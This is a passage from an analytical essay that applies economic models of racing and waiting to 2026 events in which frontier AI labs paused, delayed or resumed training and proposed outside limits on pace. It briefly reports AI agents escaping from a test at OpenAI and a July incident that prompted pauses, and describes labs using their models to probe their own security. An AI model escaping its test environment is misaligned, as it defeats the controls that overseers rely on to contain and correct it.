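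*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest labs responded by endorsing a slower pace, all within nine hours. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis and Musk backed the general direction. Zuckerberg, by contrast, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and offered Meta's own delay as an example of a company acting responsibly by itself, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

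Of these answers, Zuckerberg's best describes what the developers were doing. Each stopped when its own tests or failures gave it a reason to, and started again when it was satisfied. That can work for dangers a developer can find and fix in its own systems, but it does not help a developer that would like to wait and fears being overtaken.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to press reports, the companies committed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but none of these commitments is legally enforceable. None of the reported terms limits how fast a company may train or release models, so Google's announcement of Gemini 4 Argon the next day was consistent with the accord. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, notes that eleven weeks after Amodei's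 essay there were still no new laws or real enforcement.

On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each asked for outside limits. The main proposal on pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) is a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to develop its successors. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable superintelligent systems become relative to people. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

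The OpenAI proposal has the weakness that Barrett identified in climate agreements, where cooperation tends to collapse if nobody knows where the dangerous point lies. OpenAI has not specified any threshold. It suggests tracking how well a model predicts text, but UA.News reports that Pachocki admitted laboratories calculate this measure differently, so their results are hard to compare. A waiting period is much easier to define, although someone still has to decide which models are capable enough to trigger it.

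It is also unclear how much of a pause Amodei would want even if everyone joined. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then get ahead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if all the relevant parties joined. Hassabis had answered a similar question in Davos with "I think so". If Amodei's answer is no, Anthropic's net gain from a full pause is negative, and no amount of trust or monitoring would make one stable. A slower pace could still be in its interest.

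### What the models would have predicted

A developer without rivals would probably have made most of these decisions too. The earlier example of a $9 billion model can be extended to show how little worry a short pause requires. Suppose again that a year's delay costs $1.8 billion if the model is sound and nothing if it is flawed, since the company would not release a flawed model anyway. Each month of lost lead costs another $100 million in either case, and releasing a flawed model would cost $5 billion more than holding it back. If the wait would settle whether the model is flawed, it is worthwhile when the chance of a flaw is above

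- 2 per cent for a wait of 11 days;
- 7 per cent for six weeks;
- 14 per cent for three months.

A company whose agents have just escaped from a test would surely estimate that chance at more than 2 per cent. We can therefore infer little from OpenAI's September pause about whether it would join a pause of several months.

The way that pause ended also fits the theory of real options, because OpenAI used the time to learn. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its own defences. The models found previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI repaired them and then restarted training. But what it learned may have been incomplete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems and had not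 verified the company's repairs.

In the preemption models, developers give up valuable waiting because they fear being second. The steady flow of releases fits this, but it would also fit companies that thought their models were ready. The pauses are mild evidence against an extreme version of preemption, in which a few weeks decide who wins. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's stock market filing as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. A company that fully believed this, and thought the race was nearly over, would be unlikely to give up six weeks unless an incident forced it to.

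Choi and colleagues' model, and the drug industry evidence that Bobtcheff and colleagues cite, suggest that a developer should become more cautious when a rival's similar system fails. The best evidence of this is Amodei's September essay, in which he gives OpenAI's July incident as one of two reasons for slowing down and says every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it. Two months later, Anthropic delayed a training run although nothing had gone wrong with that model. But Anthropic had had similar incidents of its own by then, so we can't tell how much it learned from OpenAI's.

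Tan predicted that a warning shot would not stop the race, and in 2026 none did. This supports Tan's forecast more than the reasoning behind it. In Tan's model, developers race because each expects the other to go ahead whatever happens. After the July incident, developers publicly said they were more willing to slow down together, which suggests that the danger affected how they valued waiting, as it does in Abraham and colleagues' model. If so, they kept racing because they lacked a reason to expect others to wait.

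Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model requires each developer to see what the others are doing, and the industry was far from meeting this condition during the September pause. OpenAI disclosed the pause about five days after it began and the restart 22 days after it happened. If Google had stopped when it learned of OpenAI's pause and resumed when it learned of the restart, it would have paused for 28 days, more than twice as long as OpenAI. A rival that foresaw this would have had good reason not to pause at all.

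The model also applies only if developers agree on what counts as breaking the pause. The developers never set a common pace, so nobody can say whether Google's autumn releases were a violation. If Google was behind, the matching strategy may even have allowed those releases as catching up.

None of these cases directly tests the central prediction, because no group of developers ever knowingly waited together while each could break away. The cases are still evidence against the hope that a leader's visible restraint would be enough by itself to make others stop.

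### Other explanations for the same events

The developers had reasons other than safety to hold back, or to claim that they had held back. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, eleven days before it publicised its training delay in an essay. It had already disclosed the delay to investors, and a false statement to them would carry legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that the company did reschedule something. But outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the original November date, and they can't check when the delayed run begins.

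Slowing down may also save money. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, is cited by UA.News as saying that a slower race helps the labs because each new model costs so much more than the last. The savings would make a pause easier to sustain, but a developer could then want one even if no safety evidence were coming. Critics such as David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, argue that the proposed rules would favour large companies that can afford them.

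The stock market's reaction doesn't show what the delay cost. Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the essay, by about 7 per cent in the morning according to Tech Trenches and by 16 per cent according to UA.News, but an index provider was adding the company to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said its September pause had hurt it competitively, but OpenAI gave no figure.

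Release dates are also a poor guide to how rivals respond to a pause. Companies prepare major launches for weeks or months, so a pause that had begun a few days earlier could not have prompted the release of Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon. If a rival had slowed its research in response to OpenAI's pause, the effect would show up in releases in 2027, when it would be hard to separate from the effects of other events.

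Public information is also selective, because developers have a reason to announce restraint and stay quiet about acceleration. Some may also have paused without telling anyone. Google and xAI do not seem to have announced training pauses in these months, but that does not prove they had none. The public also learns little about a company's internal work when it holds back a release. Ya Libnan's article reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their strongest internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.
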